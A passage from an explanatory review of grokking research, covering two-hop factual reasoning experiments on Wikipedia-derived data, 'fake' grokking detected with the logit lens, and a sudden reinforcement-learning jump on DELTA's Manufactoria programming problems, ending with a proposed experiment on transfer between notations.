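The artificial worlds contain far more combinations than ordinary data. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025), by Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, tried to produce grokking with real facts from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. According to Zhang and colleagues, this data had a ratio of about 0.5, too low for grokking to appear. Abramov and colleagues added facts and connections until the ratio reached 6.25. The model then generalized to new pairings of combined facts but still failed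 when both facts were isolated.

Zhang and colleagues selected a densely connected part of Wikidata5M, a large database of facts, without needing to add anything. They chose the 100 best-connected people and everything directly linked to them, which gave 14,995 entities and 176 relations. They also removed queries that a model could answer by guessing a common answer for a pair of relations. On natural-language questions from this data, looped models scored 98% when only the first fact was isolated, 74% to 79% when only the second was, and 62% to 66% when both were.

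These results show that the effect isn't limited to meaningless tokens. They also suggest that a model trained on ordinary text is unlikely to grok how to combine most real facts, because the text contains too few of the possible combinations. The same may be true of calculations in a rare notation.

### Is the long wait worthwhile?

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that groks slowly ends up any better than one that learns quickly from more data. They used Wang and colleagues' artificial world but tested only transformers that share parameters between layers, so their results may not apply to standard models.

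Their model fit the training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to represent the correct bridge entity on queries with isolated facts, but often couldn't use that entity to find the answer. Accuracy settled only after about a million steps. As in modular addition, this partial progress didn't show in the test score alone.

The researchers then trained another model with extra two-hop queries, so that each isolated fact also appeared in combination with other facts, both as the first hop and as the second. By 300,000 steps, this model represented the bridge entity on every query it answered correctly. He et al. conclude that both models use the same reasoning path, and that grokking gradually connects stored facts to a path the model formed early in training for combined facts.

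That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The logit lens shows that both models represent the bridge entity, but not that they use it in the same way. The extra queries also change what the test measures, because the facts in it are no longer isolated and only their pairings are new. The comparison does show that suitable data can replace prolonged training. This result and the fast learning that Wang and colleagues saw at a ratio of 18 both count against the idea that general reasoning comes only from grokking.

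A third version added queries only for facts in second place. Accuracy again rose late in training, but the logit lens no longer showed the bridge entity in the middle layers. He and colleagues call this "fake" grokking. The bridge entity could have been present in a form the logit lens can't detect, but the model also behaved differently in the next test, which suggests the difference is real.

In that test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 2,000 new facts, mixed with 8,000 old ones and the two-hop queries built from the old ones. A person who understands how to chain facts could use a new fact immediately. The models could do this only in part:

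| Model | New fact in first place | New fact in second place |
|---|---|---|
| Grokked, with the bridge entity represented | Usually succeeds at once | Finds the bridge entity but fails to answer |
| "Fake" grokked | Fails | Fails |

The model trained quickly on extra queries did as well on new facts as the one that grokked slowly. To use new facts as the second fact in a combination, models needed either another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts. Sharing parameters between layers evidently lets models reuse knowledge, but they don't do so automatically.

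*How Do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* similarly finds that the second step generalizes only when training has included specific kinds of combination. That fits Chang and colleagues' finding that models couldn't generalize beyond the coverage of their training data.

### A sudden jump in reinforcement learning

Large models can also improve suddenly on problems they could never solve before. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of programming problems for studying this. One part is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text notation for the factories, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. The prompt explains the notation.

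In one family of problems, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given series of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because it rewarded only programs that passed every test case, and no program did.

Sun and colleagues therefore trained the model in two stages:

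1. For about 100 steps, each program earned partial credit for the share of test cases it passed. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1%.
2. The reward then went only to fully correct programs. For about 450 more steps, success stayed below 1%. It then jumped, and the final model solved the whole family.

They call this grokking, but the models in Power and colleagues' original work had perfect training accuracy long before they generalized, whereas this model was failing on its training problems too. A simpler explanation may be enough. The model made 768 attempts per step, so at a success rate of 0.1% it would produce fewer than one correct program per step on average. Once correct programs become more common, each step reinforces more of them, and progress speeds up.

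Even so, the result is good evidence that a model can acquire a procedure it showed no sign of having. On a harder family of problems, though, partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a fully correct program. Practising on related problems first could replace the partial credit, but only if they were similar in the right way. Practice with other colour patterns led to near-complete success, while practice with tapes that represented binary numbers did not, even though the two kinds of problem were about equally difficult.

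To see how far such skills transfer, Sun and colleagues trained the same model on another part of DELTA, in which it writes programs that simulate bouncing objects. They used 6,000 basic problems, and the model's success rate in training jumped to about 70% near step 200.

| What changed in the test | Programs fully correct after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing (new basic problems) | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder problems | 50–75% |
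| Medium problems | 15–50% |
| Hard problems | Below 10% |
| Two practised features combined, such as a moving box with gravity | 60–70% |
| Unusual starting conditions that produce special patterns of motion | Near 0% |

The success on combined features contrasts with the small gains in *OMEGA*, which came from an overlapping group of researchers. They suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can join separate pieces of code, while *OMEGA*'s math problems often required a new strategy. The model also writes out the whole program, so unlike the models in the two-hop experiments, it doesn't have to chain the steps internally.

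### New facts, new combinations and new notations

None of these tests checked whether a model that had grokked a problem in one notation could solve the same problem in another. The two-hop experiments changed the facts or the way they were combined. DELTA's transfer tests changed the problem's difficulty, the combination of features or the kind of motion.

Some of the experiments used more than one presentation, but they don't show transfer between formats either, because each model was trained and tested on only one. In a variation of their main experiment, Wang and colleagues gave each entity two tokens, like a first name and a surname, with up to 40 entities sharing each name. Models still generalized to new pairings, but more slowly, and still failed on isolated facts. Zhang and colleagues used both meaningless tokens and natural language.

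Manufactoria is the closest to a familiar problem in an unfamiliar format, because the model probably knows how to search for a series of colours in an ordinary programming language. But the new notation allows only a few simple operations, so the model needs a different strategy as well as different symbols. To separate the effects of these two changes, one could give the model the same problems in a notation that renames ordinary programming commands without restricting them.

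A more direct experiment would give every number two tokens, one for its digit form and one for its word form. The model would train on sums in digits until it grokked addition. It would see the word forms only in lines such as "forty-four is 44", and then have to solve sums written entirely in words.

The two-hop experiments suggest that the result might depend on which layers do the addition. A model can read both numbers in parallel, as it looks up two ages in the comparison task. If it reads the words in its lower layers and adds in its upper layers, sums in words could work immediately. But training only on sums in digits doesn't require the model to leave addition to the upper layers. If it adds in its lower layers, the meaning of "forty-four" may become available too late, much as in a two-hop question whose second fact the model learned only in isolation. Running the experiment with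 both standard and looped models would help test this, because a looped model could reuse its lower layers to add the numbers after reading them.
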